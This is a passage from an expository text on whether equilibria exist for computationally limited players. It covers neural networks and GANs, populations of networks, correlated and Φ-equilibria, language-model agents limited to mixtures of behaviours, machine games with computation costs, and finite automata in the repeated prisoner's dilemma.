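If the opponent can mix freely, the game has no equilibrium. As in the full game, the network always has an action that earns at least 0 against the opponent's strategy, so it would earn at least 0 at any equilibrium. But the network cannot play all three actions equally often, and the opponent can earn more than 0 against any other strategy, so the opponent would earn more than 0 at any equilibrium. Both cannot be true in a zero-sum game. The duality gap is 1/3 because the network can limit its loss to 1/3 by playing rock two thirds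 of the time and scissors one third, while the opponent can hold the network's payoff to 0.

A network twice as large solves the problem because it can play the equilibrium strategy of the full game. It averages the outputs of two copies of the original network, one with weight 2/3 and the other with weight −2/3, which gives each action a probability of 1/3. Its strategies still do not form a convex set, since it cannot play rock three quarters of the time and paper the rest of the time.

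### A generator that cannot match its data

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other in a zero-sum game. The generator turns random numbers into samples, such as images, and the discriminator is trained to tell them from real data. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) proved in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* that even very simple versions of this game can lack a Nash equilibrium.

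In this construction, the real data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation σ greater than 1. In one dimension, the generator draws z from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and outputs wz + u. It can choose any shift u, but w must lie between −1 and 1, so its samples are never as spread out as the data. Designers often impose such limits on the weights to make training more stable.

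Suppose σ is 2 and the generator chooses w = 1 and u = 0. In the original GAN, the best discriminator gives each sample the probability that it is real, assuming that real and generated samples are equally common. This probability is 0.33 for a sample at 0, 0.69 at 2 and 0.94 at 3, because samples far from the centre are more likely to come from the real distribution, which is wider. The generator can therefore do better by shifting all its samples to one side, and u = 0 is its worst possible shift against this discriminator. But once the generator moves, the discriminator's best response changes, and the generator can again do better by moving.

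Farnia and Ozdaglar showed that this happens whatever w and u the generator chooses. If the discriminator plays its best response to the generator's current choice and then stays fixed, the generator's loss is strictly concave in u, so it has no minimum when u can take any value. Bounding u would not create an equilibrium either. At the right-hand end of its range, for example, the generator would gain by moving left, where the real data are. Farnia and Ozdaglar also proved non-existence for two kinds of GAN based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another.

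The result depends on how the generator is limited. If it can reproduce the data exactly, there is an equilibrium in which the discriminator gives every sample the same score. Farnia and Ozdaglar consider this case of little interest because the generator has only memorised its training samples. An equilibrium also exists in the Wasserstein games if σ is less than 1 and the size of w must be at least 1. The generator's samples are then too spread out, so the discriminator gives higher scores near the centre, and the generator cannot gain by moving its samples away from it.

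Farnia and Ozdaglar also tested whether practical training reaches an equilibrium. They trained three standard GANs on images of handwritten digits and of faces for 200,000 generator steps each, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. At an equilibrium, the generator could not have reduced its loss. In all six experiments the loss fell rapidly, while the images got worse. The networks had therefore not reached even a local equilibrium, although this does not prove that none existed.

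Farnia and Ozdaglar proposed the proximal equilibrium as an alternative, in which the discriminator may adjust when the generator deviates but is penalised for moving far. With an infinite penalty this is a Nash equilibrium, and with no penalty the generator minimises its worst-case loss. They proved that Wasserstein GANs have a proximal equilibrium under certain conditions, including a convexity condition on the discriminator's best responses. When they repeated the experiment with a discriminator that could adjust in this way, the loss and the images changed little in five of the six cases.

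### One large network in place of many small ones

The doubled network for rock-paper-scissors illustrates a more general result. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a network's weights from its model, the function or probability distribution that the weights produce. In many zero-sum games, each player's payoff is concave in its own model but not in its weights. The paper uses this concavity to prove that large networks can reach an approximate equilibrium against smaller ones.

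1. Suppose each player can use any average of the models that small networks produce. These averages form a convex set, so a minimax theorem by Maurice Sion guarantees that the game has a value.
2. A player can come close to this value with a limited number of networks. If it draws K small networks at random from its optimal mixture and gives them equal weight, the error shrinks as K grows. To keep the error below ε against every small opponent, K must grow roughly in proportion to the opponent's number of parameters divided by ε².
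3. One large network can do the work of K small ones. If the models are functions, the large network runs the small ones side by side and averages their outputs. If the models are random strategies, it takes a random number between 0 and 1, divides that range into K intervals and imitates a different small network in each.

The random number plays the same role as the coin toss that restores the equilibrium in Zinkevich's game. Gidel and colleagues give the example of AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II. Its network receives a randomly drawn description of how to begin the game, so it can follow a different plan for each draw.

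The theorem assumes that the payoff is linear in each player's model, the weights are bounded, and small changes in the weights have a limited effect on the payoff. The probability that one random strategy beats another is linear in each player's model, and so is the payoff in a Wasserstein GAN. The original GAN's payoff is not linear, because it contains the logarithm of the discriminator's output. For random strategies, the proof also requires ReLU networks with a single random input.

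The size of the large network depends on the precision wanted. If the small networks have m parameters and D is the most that a player can change the payoff by switching networks, the large network needs about

(2Dm/ε)²

parameters, times a logarithmic factor. Halving ε therefore requires roughly four times as many parameters. If D is 1, ε is 0.1 and the small networks have 1,000 parameters, the formula gives 400 million. With the logarithmic factor, this becomes about 6 billion if the bounds on the weights and on the payoff's sensitivity to them are both 1. This is enough in every game that meets the assumptions, but a particular game may need far less, as rock-paper-scissors shows.

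The guarantee covers only deviations to small networks. Another large network might still exploit the strategy, so the result does not establish a restricted equilibrium among networks of the same size.

Gidel and colleagues also trained a single pair of networks on a continuous version of Colonel Blotto with three battlefields. Each network had four hidden layers of 16 units and 16 random inputs, more than the theorem allows. As training went on, an opponent playing a best response gained less and less. The networks learned to avoid dividing their forces evenly or putting them all on one battlefield, both of which are easy to exploit.

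### Populations of networks

A player can also keep several networks and draw one at random before play. Glicksberg's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in such draws if the set of permitted weights is compact and payoffs are continuous. *Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Hsieh, Liu and Cevher) applies this idea to GANs by searching for a mixed equilibrium over networks instead of a single best pair.

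Policy-space response oracles, a method that Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, builds the population step by step. It starts with a few networks, measures how they do against each other and computes an equilibrium of the small game in which each network counts as one action. It then trains a new network to beat the opponents' equilibrium mixture, adds it to the population and repeats. If no new network can do better, the mixture is an equilibrium of the full game.

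Suppose both players use the one-weight network above and start with only w = 1, which always plays rock. The best response is w = −1, which plays paper. In the game with these two networks, both players choose paper, so the next addition is w = 0, which plays scissors. The three networks now form ordinary rock-paper-scissors, and each player picks each network with probability 1/3. No other weight does better against this mixture, so the process ends. With large networks, training may miss an improvement, and the process can stop too early.

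A finite population may also be unable to reach an exact equilibrium. *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) presents an example by Samuel Karlin in which two players each choose a number between 0 and 1. The payoffs are smooth, but in the only mixed equilibrium each player randomises over infinitely many numbers. An approximate equilibrium needs only finitely many, by the sampling argument in step 2 above.

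### Local equilibria

Training by gradient descent makes small changes to the weights, so researchers often look for a local equilibrium, where no player can gain by a sufficiently small change to its own weights. This is a weaker requirement than Nash equilibrium, but some games have no local equilibrium either. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, give the example sin(x + y), where one player chooses x to minimise the function and the other chooses y to maximise it. At the function's maximum, the first player gains by moving in either direction, and at its minimum, the second player does. Everywhere else, both players can gain by a small move.

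Cai and colleagues show that the pursuit game with squared distance and positions between −1 and 1 also has no local equilibrium, because one of the players can always gain by a small move.

A still weaker condition is that no player has a first-order gain, meaning that its payoff doesn't slope upward in any direction the player can move. Points that meet this condition always exist if the sets of weights are convex and compact and the payoffs are smooth. But a player can do badly even when the condition holds. In the pursuit game, it holds whenever the two players are in the same position, which is the worst possible outcome for the evader.

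Jin and colleagues argue that GANs are better described as games in which the generator chooses its weights first and the discriminator then responds. At a global minimax point of such a game, the first player minimises its worst-case loss and the second plays a best response. This point always exists if the payoff is continuous and the strategy sets are compact. In the pursuit game between 0 and 1, a pursuer who moves first goes to 1/2 and loses 1/4. If the evader moves first, the pursuer catches it and loses nothing. The solution therefore depends on the order of play, and the first player may want to change its choice after seeing the response.

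### Correlated play

Players can also coordinate their random choices. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a strategy for every player from a joint distribution and tells each player only its own. No player can gain by departing from this advice. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player must decide whether to follow the advice before seeing it.

Suppose a mediator in rock-paper-scissors picks one of the six outcomes that are not ties, with equal probability, and tells each player which action to play. A player earns 0 on average by following the advice, and also by ignoring it and always playing the same action, so this distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player told to play rock knows that the opponent will play paper or scissors, and can earn 1/2 on average instead of 0 by switching to scissors. The distribution is therefore not a correlated equilibrium.

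Cai and colleagues study a more flexible concept, the Φ-equilibrium. Φ is a set of rules for changing one's strategy, such as "replace any strategy with this one" or "move a little in this direction". In a Φ-equilibrium, no player gains on average by applying one of these rules to the mediator's advice. If Φ is finite, learning algorithms can efficiently find an approximate equilibrium even without concavity.

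They also proved results for infinite sets of small changes in strategy, such as moving a small part of the way towards some fixed strategy. If all players use gradient descent, their record of play approaches an approximate equilibrium for such changes. The remaining gain from a change of size δ is proportional to δ². This guarantee applies to the joint record of all training steps and may not hold for the final networks. To use it, the players would have to save their networks throughout training, pick one training step at random together, and all use their networks from that step.

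*Expected Variational Inequalities* (2025) defines local Φ-equilibria without Cai and colleagues' limit on the size of the change. It gives an algorithm that lets players learn independently. The number of rounds and the work per round grow only polynomially with the number of parameters and the precision.

The table summarises which solutions always exist when weights come from a convex, compact set and payoffs are smooth.

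| Solution | Always exists? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium with one network per player | No | – |
| Local equilibrium | No | Ignores large changes |
| First-order local equilibrium | Yes | A player may be at its worst point |
| Global minimax point (zero-sum games) | Yes | Depends on who moves first |
| Mixed equilibrium over networks | Yes | May need infinitely many networks |
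| Correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium | Yes | Players need a shared random draw |
| Φ-equilibrium | Yes | Covers only the chosen changes |

A particular game may still have a Nash equilibrium in which each player uses a single network. *Computing normalized Nash equilibria for generalized Nash games with nonconvex players* (Harwood and Papageorgiou, 2025) gives a method that finds a normalized equilibrium whenever one exists, without requiring convexity. A normalized equilibrium is a special kind of equilibrium for games in which players' choices restrict each other.

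### Language models limited to a few behaviours

A language model can produce too many different texts for anyone to list all its strategies, so researchers often limit each model to a few options, such as tones of voice or styles of argument. Nash's theorem then applies if each model can randomise over these options. In *LLM Active Alignment*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) allow a continuous range of behaviour by letting each model mix several fixed behaviours.

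The players are language models that run social media accounts. People are divided into groups, for example by political leaning or personality, and a separate language model represents the opinions of each group. A player's strategy is the set of probabilities with which it answers as each group's model would. Its payoff rises with the size of the groups it favours and falls as its probabilities become more similar to those of other players. It also receives a penalty for combining inconsistent opinions.

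The possible lists of weights form a simplex, and each player's payoff is concave in its own weights, so Rosen's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues derived a formula for the equilibrium in which every group receives a positive weight. Except for a few special values of the incentives, there is at most one such equilibrium, and all players use the same weights in it. If the formula gives a zero or negative weight, then in every equilibrium some player ignores at least one group.

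Suppose there are two players and two groups, which make up 60% and 40% of the population. Let A be the importance of audience size and B the importance of being different. With only two groups, the penalty for inconsistency is the same for all weights, so it does not affect the players' choices. In the equilibrium that the formula describes, both players give the larger group a weight of

1/2 + A/(10B).

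If A and B are both 1, this weight is 0.6. If A is more than five times B, both players ignore the smaller group, an outcome Wang and colleagues call political exclusion.

When A and B are both 1, there is another equilibrium, in which one player represents only the larger group and the other only the smaller one. Leaving out the constant penalty, they earn 0.6 and 0.4, whereas both earn 0 when they use the same weights. Wang and colleagues focus on equilibria with positive weights because they assume that any zero weight means a group is excluded. In this example, the two players together represent both groups even though each ignores one.

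The payoff's concavity depends on how Wang and colleagues define the penalty for inconsistency. For each pair of groups, they multiply the disagreement between the groups by the square of the sum of their weights. If three groups all disagree equally, a player that puts all its weight on one group is penalized more than a player that mixes all three evenly. Multiplying the disagreement by the product of the two weights instead would remove the penalty for a player that puts all its weight on one group, but the payoff would no longer be concave, so Rosen's theorem would not apply. An equilibrium would still exist in this game because the penalty for similarity affects both players in a pair equally, which gives the game a potential function.

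Wang and colleagues used the formula to calculate equilibria for many combinations of incentives. When versions of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, represented the personality groups, at least one group's weight fell below 5% in 4.5% of cases for the reasoning version and 0.5% for the ordinary one. These are predictions about players that choose weights to maximise the assumed payoffs, but the language models did not choose any weights. A model that could also answer in other ways might gain by leaving the equilibrium.

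The payoffs also leave out how a conversation develops. If a model draws a new group for each reply, it may contradict itself, much as the forgetful shooter sends the ball wide. A payoff that depends on the whole conversation may then not be concave in the weights. Drawing one group at the start would solve the problem, as it would for the shooter.

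## Agents that pay for computation

The forgetful players and small networks in the earlier examples cannot play some strategies. Other agents can play every strategy but have to pay for the computation. For example, a language model may reason at length before it answers, and its owner pays for the extra computing time. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) explain in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* that some game theorists model limited computation with a charge and others with a hard cap. A charge changes the payoffs, and Nash's proof works only if a mixture of strategies earns at least the average of what those strategies earn.

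### Games in which players choose programs

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, study machine games, in which each player chooses a program to play on its behalf.

1. Each player chooses a program from a given set. Programs may toss fair coins while they run.
2. Chance draws an input for each program, which represents the player's private information.
3. Each program reads its input and outputs an action.
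4. A complexity function assigns a number to each program's run. The number can stand for running time, memory, the length of the program or the trouble of replacing a familiar program with a new one.
5. The inputs, actions and complexities determine the payoffs. A player's payoff may fall as its own program's complexity rises. It may also depend on the other programs' complexities, as when a player only wants to finish first.

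The definition of a Nash equilibrium stays the same, with programs in place of strategies.

Halpern and Pass illustrate the cost of computation with a one-player game. The player's program receives a random odd number with n binary digits and either says whether it is prime or declines to answer. The player earns 2 for a correct answer and 1 for declining, but loses 1,000 for a wrong answer. If computation is free, the player should test the number and answer correctly. But a correct answer earns only 1 more than declining, so if the test costs more than 1, the player should decline.

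Guessing without running the test earns more than declining only if the guess is right more than 99.9% of the time. About 3% of odd numbers with 100 binary digits are prime, so a program that always answers "composite" loses about 27 on average. Primes become rare enough for this guess to earn more than declining only above about 2,900 binary digits.

For any particular number, some program gives the right answer without calculating anything. The player cannot take advantage of this, because it chooses the program before it sees the number. An equilibrium strategy in an ordinary game is still a best response after the player learns its private information, but in a machine game it may not be. Declining can be the best plan overall even though, for every number, the correct one-word answer would have given a higher payoff.

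When computation reduces a player's payoff, a randomised program can be strictly better than every deterministic one, which never happens in Nash's setting. For example, the fastest practical tests for primes are randomised and have a tiny chance of error. If they are fast enough to be worth running and all deterministic tests take too long, the player's best program is randomised.

### A fee for randomising

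Rock-paper-scissors has no Nash equilibrium when players are charged extra for randomising. Halpern and Pass charge 1 for a program that always plays the same action and 2 for a program that randomises, but the result holds for any extra charge above zero.

Whatever the opponent does, some single action earns at least as much as any mixture. A player that randomises therefore does better by switching to that action, which saves c. So no randomising program is a best response, and both players would have to use fixed actions at an equilibrium. But whichever fixed actions they use, one player can gain by switching, so there is no equilibrium.

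In Halpern and Pass's proof, the player switches to the action that beats the opponent's most likely move, which is not always the best reply. If the opponent plays rock 45% of the time, paper 15% and scissors 40%, paper earns 0.05 on average but rock earns 0.25. The proof works with a very small charge only if the player switches to a best reply instead.

Kakutani's theorem does not apply here because the best-response sets are not convex. Against an opponent that mixes evenly, playing rock, paper or scissors with certainty is a best response, but every mixture of them earns c less. A single coin toss before play restored the equilibrium in Zinkevich's game and the penalty shoot-out, but in this game the toss itself costs money.

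If the charge c is small, however, the game still has an approximate equilibrium. When both players mix evenly, neither can gain more than c by switching. As long as c is at most 1, no other pair of programs comes closer to an exact equilibrium, because a player that randomises can always gain at least c by switching, and if neither player randomises, one of them can gain at least 1.

People find it hard to act at random, so a model with a direct penalty for randomizing may describe them well. It fits most software less well, because a computer can generate random numbers with very little computation. But Halpern and Pass show that a Nash equilibrium can fail to exist even when randomizing carries no penalty.

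### Fair coins cannot produce exactly one third

Suppose the first 10,000 steps of computation are free and each later step lowers the agent's payoff. Programs can randomise only by tossing fair coins. A program that always stops within T steps can toss at most T coins. All 2ᵀ sequences of T tosses are equally likely, so if m of them lead to rock, the program plays rock with probability m/2ᵀ. This cannot equal 1/3, because 3m would then equal 2ᵀ, which is not divisible by 3.

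The game has no equilibrium. Some fixed action is always a best reply and takes only a few steps to play, so a player whose program sometimes runs past the free limit would do better by switching to that action. At an equilibrium, both programs would therefore always stop within the limit and incur no charge. The players would then have to choose evenly among rock, paper and scissors, as in the only equilibrium of the ordinary game, but no program that always stops within the limit can do so.

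A program can still come very close to an even mixture. It tosses a coin twice and plays rock after two heads, paper after heads then tails, and scissors after tails then heads. After two tails it tosses twice more, and if it gets two tails k times in a row, it plays rock.

All k double tosses come up tails with probability 4⁻ᵏ. Otherwise the three actions are equally likely. The program therefore plays paper and scissors with probability (1 − 4⁻ᵏ)/3 each, and rock with probability (1 − 4⁻ᵏ)/3 + 4⁻ᵏ. An opponent that always plays paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so its expected payoff is the difference between those two probabilities:

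(1 − 4⁻ᵏ)/3 + 4⁻ᵏ − (1 − 4⁻ᵏ)/3 = 4⁻ᵏ.

Always playing rock earns 0 and always playing scissors loses 4⁻ᵏ. If both players use this program, each has an expected payoff of 0 and can gain at most 4⁻ᵏ by switching.

| Double tosses (k) | Rock | Paper and scissors, each | Opponent's possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | 0.3340 | 0.3330 | 0.00098 |
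| 10 | 0.3333340 | 0.3333330 | 0.00000095 |

With 10,000 tosses, k is 5,000 and the possible gain is about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. The result also depends on the number 3. In a game whose equilibrium probabilities are all 1/2, one coin toss produces them exactly, so the equilibrium still exists.

### Free computation

If computation costs nothing, an equilibrium exists under mild conditions, but Nash's theorem alone does not prove this. Halpern and Pass assume that there are finitely many inputs and that the programs' outputs have a maximum length, so there are finitely many actions. They also assume that the game is computable, meaning that programs can calculate its payoffs and the probabilities of its inputs to any desired accuracy.

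Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium among all mixed strategies, whose probabilities can be any real numbers. But there are only as many programs as whole numbers, so most of these probabilities cannot be produced by any program. In rock-paper-scissors, programs can always play the same move or play all three with equal probability, but almost all other mixed strategies are impossible for them. The strategies that programs can play do not form a compact set, because a sequence of them may converge to a strategy that no program can play. The proof avoids this problem in four steps.

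1. Ignore the programs and treat the game as an ordinary finite one. By Nash's theorem it has an equilibrium, though perhaps one with uncomputable probabilities.
2. Write the conditions for an equilibrium as polynomial inequalities. Each probability is at least zero, each player's probabilities sum to 1, and no action earns more than the player's current strategy. All the coefficients are computable.
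3. Apply a theorem by Alfred Tarski and Abraham Seidenberg. The computable numbers form a real closed field, which means that they include the square roots of their positive members and a root of every polynomial of odd degree with computable coefficients. The theorem implies that if a finite system of polynomial inequalities with computable coefficients has any solution in real numbers, it also has a computable one. Some equilibrium therefore has computable probabilities.
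4. Construct a program that plays with these probabilities. The program divides the line from 0 to 1 into one interval per action, each as long as that action's probability. It then tosses coins to generate the binary digits of a random number, and stops when the digits show which interval the number lies in.

For rock-paper-scissors, the intervals meet at 1/3 and 2/3. The probability that n tosses have not determined the interval is 2/2ⁿ, which is about 0.2% after ten tosses. The program eventually stops with probability 1, but no fixed number of steps is always enough. Programs can therefore mix evenly when all computation is free, but not when only the first 10,000 steps are free.

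### Costly programs with free randomisation

An equilibrium also exists when programs cost money to run, provided that choosing among them at random is free. In Halpern and Pass's model, players can use any of a finite set of deterministic programs, each with its own costs, or any program that draws one of these at random and runs it. If players pay only for the program they draw, every computable game with finitely many inputs has an equilibrium.

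The proof treats each deterministic program as a single action whose payoff includes its cost. The cost of a mixture is then the average cost of its parts, so payoffs are linear and Nash's theorem applies. The argument from the previous proof then shows that a program can carry out the equilibrium mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, if each fixed action costs 1, an even mixture also costs 1. Mixing evenly is again an equilibrium, and each player's expected payoff is −1.

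Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai make the same assumption about mixtures in *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*. In one example, two players compete at computer chess for a prize of $100,000. Each can buy program A for $10,000 or the stronger program B for $50,000. The table shows their expected earnings after costs, in thousands of dollars, with White's first.

| | Black buys A | Black buys B |
|---|---|---|
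| White buys A | 45, 35 | 3, 37 |
| White buys B | 43, −3 | 1, −1 |

White wins more often than Black when both use the same program. At the only equilibrium, however, White buys program A, Black buys program B, and Black wins 87% of the time. Program B raises White's chance of winning by 38 percentage points, which is worth $38,000, but it costs $40,000 more than A. It raises Black's chance by 42 points, which is worth more than the extra $40,000.

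A zero-sum game is no longer zero-sum when strategies have costs, but Ben-Sasson and colleagues show that it keeps many of the same properties. They compare it with a game in which each player pays its costs to the opponent. That game is zero-sum, and it has the same best responses because the cost payment a player receives depends only on the opponent's strategy. Fictitious play therefore still leads to an equilibrium.

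They also show that a potential game remains a potential game when strategies have costs, since one can subtract all the costs from the potential. With finitely many programs, such a game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and this remains an equilibrium if randomising has an extra cost.

*Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) applies a similar argument to language models. Each player chooses a prompt, which shapes how its model reasons and therefore how it acts. If each player has a finite set of prompts and can choose among them at random, an equilibrium exists. The models' actions may still fall short of what unrestricted players would do. Charging players for prompts that lead to longer reasoning would change the payoffs, but an equilibrium would still exist by the same argument.

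### Costs that create an equilibrium

A charge for computation can also create an equilibrium. In one example, two players each name a whole number, and the player with the higher number wins 100. If they name the same number, they get 50 each. Without a charge, this game has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies, because a player can always name a number high enough to win almost every time. For the same reason, it has no approximate equilibrium in which each player could gain only a little by changing strategy.

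Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, let payoffs shrink while the programs compute. If a player loses 1% of its remaining payoff with each step, less than 0.005% is left after 1,000 steps. Larger numbers generally take longer to produce, so winning with a large enough number is worth almost nothing. In general, if the players lose fractions d₁ and d₂ per step, there is an approximate equilibrium in which neither can gain more than d₁ + d₂ by switching programs. The proof leaves out programs so slow that their payoffs are negligible and applies Nash's theorem to the finite set that remains. As before, randomising doesn't reduce payoffs, because the players can draw a program at random without delay.

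The proof requires bounded payoffs. If a player earned 2ⁱ for naming the number i, the reward would grow much faster than the time needed to write i down, and the players would have no best or nearly best choice.

A penalty for switching programs can turn an approximate equilibrium into an exact one. Halpern and Pass observe that if no player can gain more than ε by switching, and the penalty is greater than ε, all players will keep their programs. A small penalty would therefore keep both players using the coin-tossing program for rock-paper-scissors.

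### Tit for tat when memory costs money

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, reducing players' payoffs for the memory they use can support cooperation. Halpern and Pass use the following payoffs, with the row player's listed first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | −5, 5 |
| Defect | 5, −5 | −3, −3 |

Suppose two players repeat this game for N rounds and both know N. Without costs, they defect in every round of any equilibrium. Both defect in the last round because nothing follows it, so neither gains from cooperating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

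In the machine game, each program receives the opponent's last move as an input in every round. Tit for tat only has to copy that move, so it needs no memory, while any program that uses memory pays a charge α. A reward in round m counts for δᵐ times its size. Halpern and Pass prove that it is an equilibrium for both players to use tit for tat if N is more than 2, δ is between 0.5 and 1, and

α ≥ 2δᴺ.

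To see why, consider the ways in which a player might try to exploit an opponent that uses tit for tat.

- It could cooperate until the last round and then defect. This raises its reward in that round from 3 to 5, a gain of 2δᴺ after discounting. But the program has to count the rounds, which takes memory, and the condition on α makes the memory cost at least as much as the gain.
- It could defect in an earlier round k, which gains 2δᵏ. The opponent then defects in the next round, where the player gets at most −3 instead of 3. It loses at least 6δᵏ⁺¹, which outweighs the gain if δ is above 1/3.
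- It could use a program without memory that defects at random and may happen to do so for the first time in the last round. Let p be the probability of this. The program cannot distinguish the last round from the one before, so it is at least as likely to defect for the first time in round N − 1. Together these possibilities change its payoff by at most pδᴺ⁻¹(2 − 4δ), which is negative if δ is above 0.5.

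The charge can be very small in a long game. If δ is 0.9, α must be at least 0.70 for 10 rounds, but only 0.010 for 50 rounds and 0.00005 for 100. Over 50 rounds, cooperation earns each player about 27. But the charge does not guarantee cooperation, because defecting throughout is still an equilibrium and also takes no memory.

If only one player loses payoff for using memory, that player can play tit for tat while the other cooperates until the last round and then defects. If the round number were displayed to both players with no loss of payoff, each could defect in the last round without remembering anything.

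Halpern and Pass acknowledge that computation costs can explain almost any behaviour, because any set of strategies that programs can carry out becomes an equilibrium if all other programs are expensive enough. Such an explanation therefore needs separate evidence about the costs. Halpern and Pass suggest showing people a counter of the remaining rounds. If people then behave differently, that would suggest that remembering the round number is costly for them.

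### Charging for each state

Whether tit for tat is an equilibrium depends on what counts as memory. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) studies players that choose finite automata to play an infinitely repeated game. Each state of an automaton specifies an action, and the opponent's move determines the next state. Each player cares first about its average payoff and then, if two automata earn the same, prefers the one with fewer states.

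Tit for tat needs two states in this model, one for cooperating and one for defecting, because only the automaton's state records the opponent's last move. If both players use tit for tat, they always cooperate and never enter the defecting state. Either player can remove that state without changing its average payoff, so tit for tat is not an equilibrium. Halpern and Pass avoid this problem by supplying the opponent's last move as a free input.

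Players can make the punishing state worth keeping by starting in it. Both automata defect in the first round, then cooperate and return to the state only if the other player defects. This is a Nash equilibrium, since an automaton without the state would earn less. But after the first round, both players would like to remove it. Rubinstein therefore required each automaton to remain optimal at every later stage of the game, and proved that permanent cooperation is then impossible. The players must either end up defecting forever or take turns exploiting each other.

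Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, showed that even ordinary Nash equilibria change greatly when players prefer automata with fewer states. Without this preference, an infinitely repeated game typically has a wide range of equilibrium payoffs. In symmetric games with two actions per player, if the number of states only breaks ties between equal payoffs, all equilibrium payoffs lie on one of the two diagonals of the payoff table. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players can move between joint cooperation and joint defection, or between the two outcomes in which only one of them defects, but they cannot combine outcomes from both diagonals.

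This sudden change affects only exact equilibria. Players that ignore very small gains would not remove an unused state, so tit for tat would still be an approximate equilibrium. Fortnow and Santhanam proved a similar result for finite games in which each player moves once. As the cost of time approaches zero, each equilibrium of the original game corresponds to an approximate equilibrium of the game with costs, and the most a player can gain by switching strategies also approaches zero.

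When a game deducts from a player's payoff for each state in the player's program, the player has a reason to forget. Halpern and Pass (2018) point out in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* that a player may rationally choose a program with too few states to record everything that has happened. Unlike the shooter in the penalty game, this player chooses what to forget.

### The cost of choosing a program

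The main objection to machine games is that they reduce a player's payoff for running a program but not for choosing it. In the game with prime numbers, a player for whom testing one number takes too much computation is assumed to know, without any computation, how long every possible test would take and which program is best. Rubinstein also left out the computation needed to work out the best rule. Including it is difficult because the player would need another program to make the choice, and choosing that program would also take computation.

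Halpern and Pass reply that the model suits players with enough experience to know how the available programs behave. A developer who has tested a dozen versions of an agent before using it many times is in roughly this position. They add that the model can allow for uncertainty about running times by letting chance partly determine a program's complexity. But they concede that a player would then have to estimate the probabilities, which also takes computation.

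They suggest starting each player with a few programs that it understands. One of these would "think", either by searching for further programs or by improving the estimates of what the known ones cost and earn. The player could stop thinking and act at any time, and a best response would be the best choice among the options known so far. *Nash equilibrium when players account for the complexity of their forecasts* (Eliaz, 2003) is more limited, adding a small cost for complicated predictions of the opponent's behaviour. In their 2018 paper, Halpern and Pass still regarded it as an open question how to charge players for working out costs and beliefs, and how such charges would affect the definition of an equilibrium.

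## Agents with a fixed limit on computation, and agents that reason about each other

A developer can also limit an agent's computation with a hard cap, for example by stopping any program that runs for more than a second. Halpern and Pass credit the game theorist Abraham Neyman with starting this line of research. A cap leaves the payoffs unchanged, so it avoids the problem that charges for computation cause in Nash's proof. But the existence of an equilibrium can depend on whether the cap is fixed or can grow without bound.

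### A fixed cap and an open-ended class

Suppose a program may be at most L bits long and may run for at most T steps, after which it takes some default action. There are fewer than 2ᴸ⁺¹ such programs, so a game in which each player picks one of them is finite. It therefore has an equilibrium, by Nash's theorem, in which the players draw their programs at random. This requires that the draw, which happens before the programs run, not count against the limits on the programs. For example, a program that can toss at most 10,000 fair coins cannot play rock, paper and scissors with probability exactly 1/3 each, but a player can achieve these probabilities by drawing with equal chance from three short programs, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors.

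Computer scientists often define limited computation more loosely. A polynomial-time program must stop within a number of steps given by some polynomial in the length n of its input, such as n² or n³. No single polynomial limits every program in this class, because for every polynomial there is a larger one, so a player may have no best response.

In the earlier game, where the player who names the higher number wins and equal numbers split the prize, a fixed cap on computation means there is a largest number M that any permitted program can write before it has to stop. Naming M is a best response to everything, so both players naming M is an equilibrium. With polynomial-time programs there is no such number, because a program with a higher exponent can write more digits. On an input of ten symbols, a program with n² steps can write 100 digits, a program with n³ steps can write 1,000, and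 so on.

With polynomial-time programs, the game therefore has no equilibrium, not even an approximate one in which players could gain only a little by switching strategies. As before, a player can always name a number high enough to win almost every time, even against a mixed strategy. Each fixed cap gives an equilibrium, but M grows without limit as the cap rises, so these equilibria do not approach any polynomial-time strategy.

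### Cooperation with a limited number of states

Neyman studied a fixed limit on computation in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma for T rounds, and both know T. As in Rubinstein's model, each chooses a finite automaton, but here the players have no preference for fewer states and only face a limit on how many they can use. There are finitely many automata within that limit, so an equilibrium always exists if players can choose their automata at random. The limit changes which outcomes are equilibria. Without it, the players defect in every round in equilibrium.

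Tit for tat, which needs two states, shows how a cap can support cooperation. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier example, where joint cooperation earns each player 3 per round, but there is no discounting. As before, the only way to exploit tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect.

An automaton needs T states to defect for the first time in round T. Its opponent makes the same move in every earlier round, so the automaton can count rounds only by moving to a new state each time. With fewer than T states, it would return to an earlier state and repeat the same moves forever. Tit for tat by both players is therefore an equilibrium in a game of 100 rounds if each has between 2 and 99 states. With only one state, a player must always cooperate or always defect, and in equilibrium both defect.

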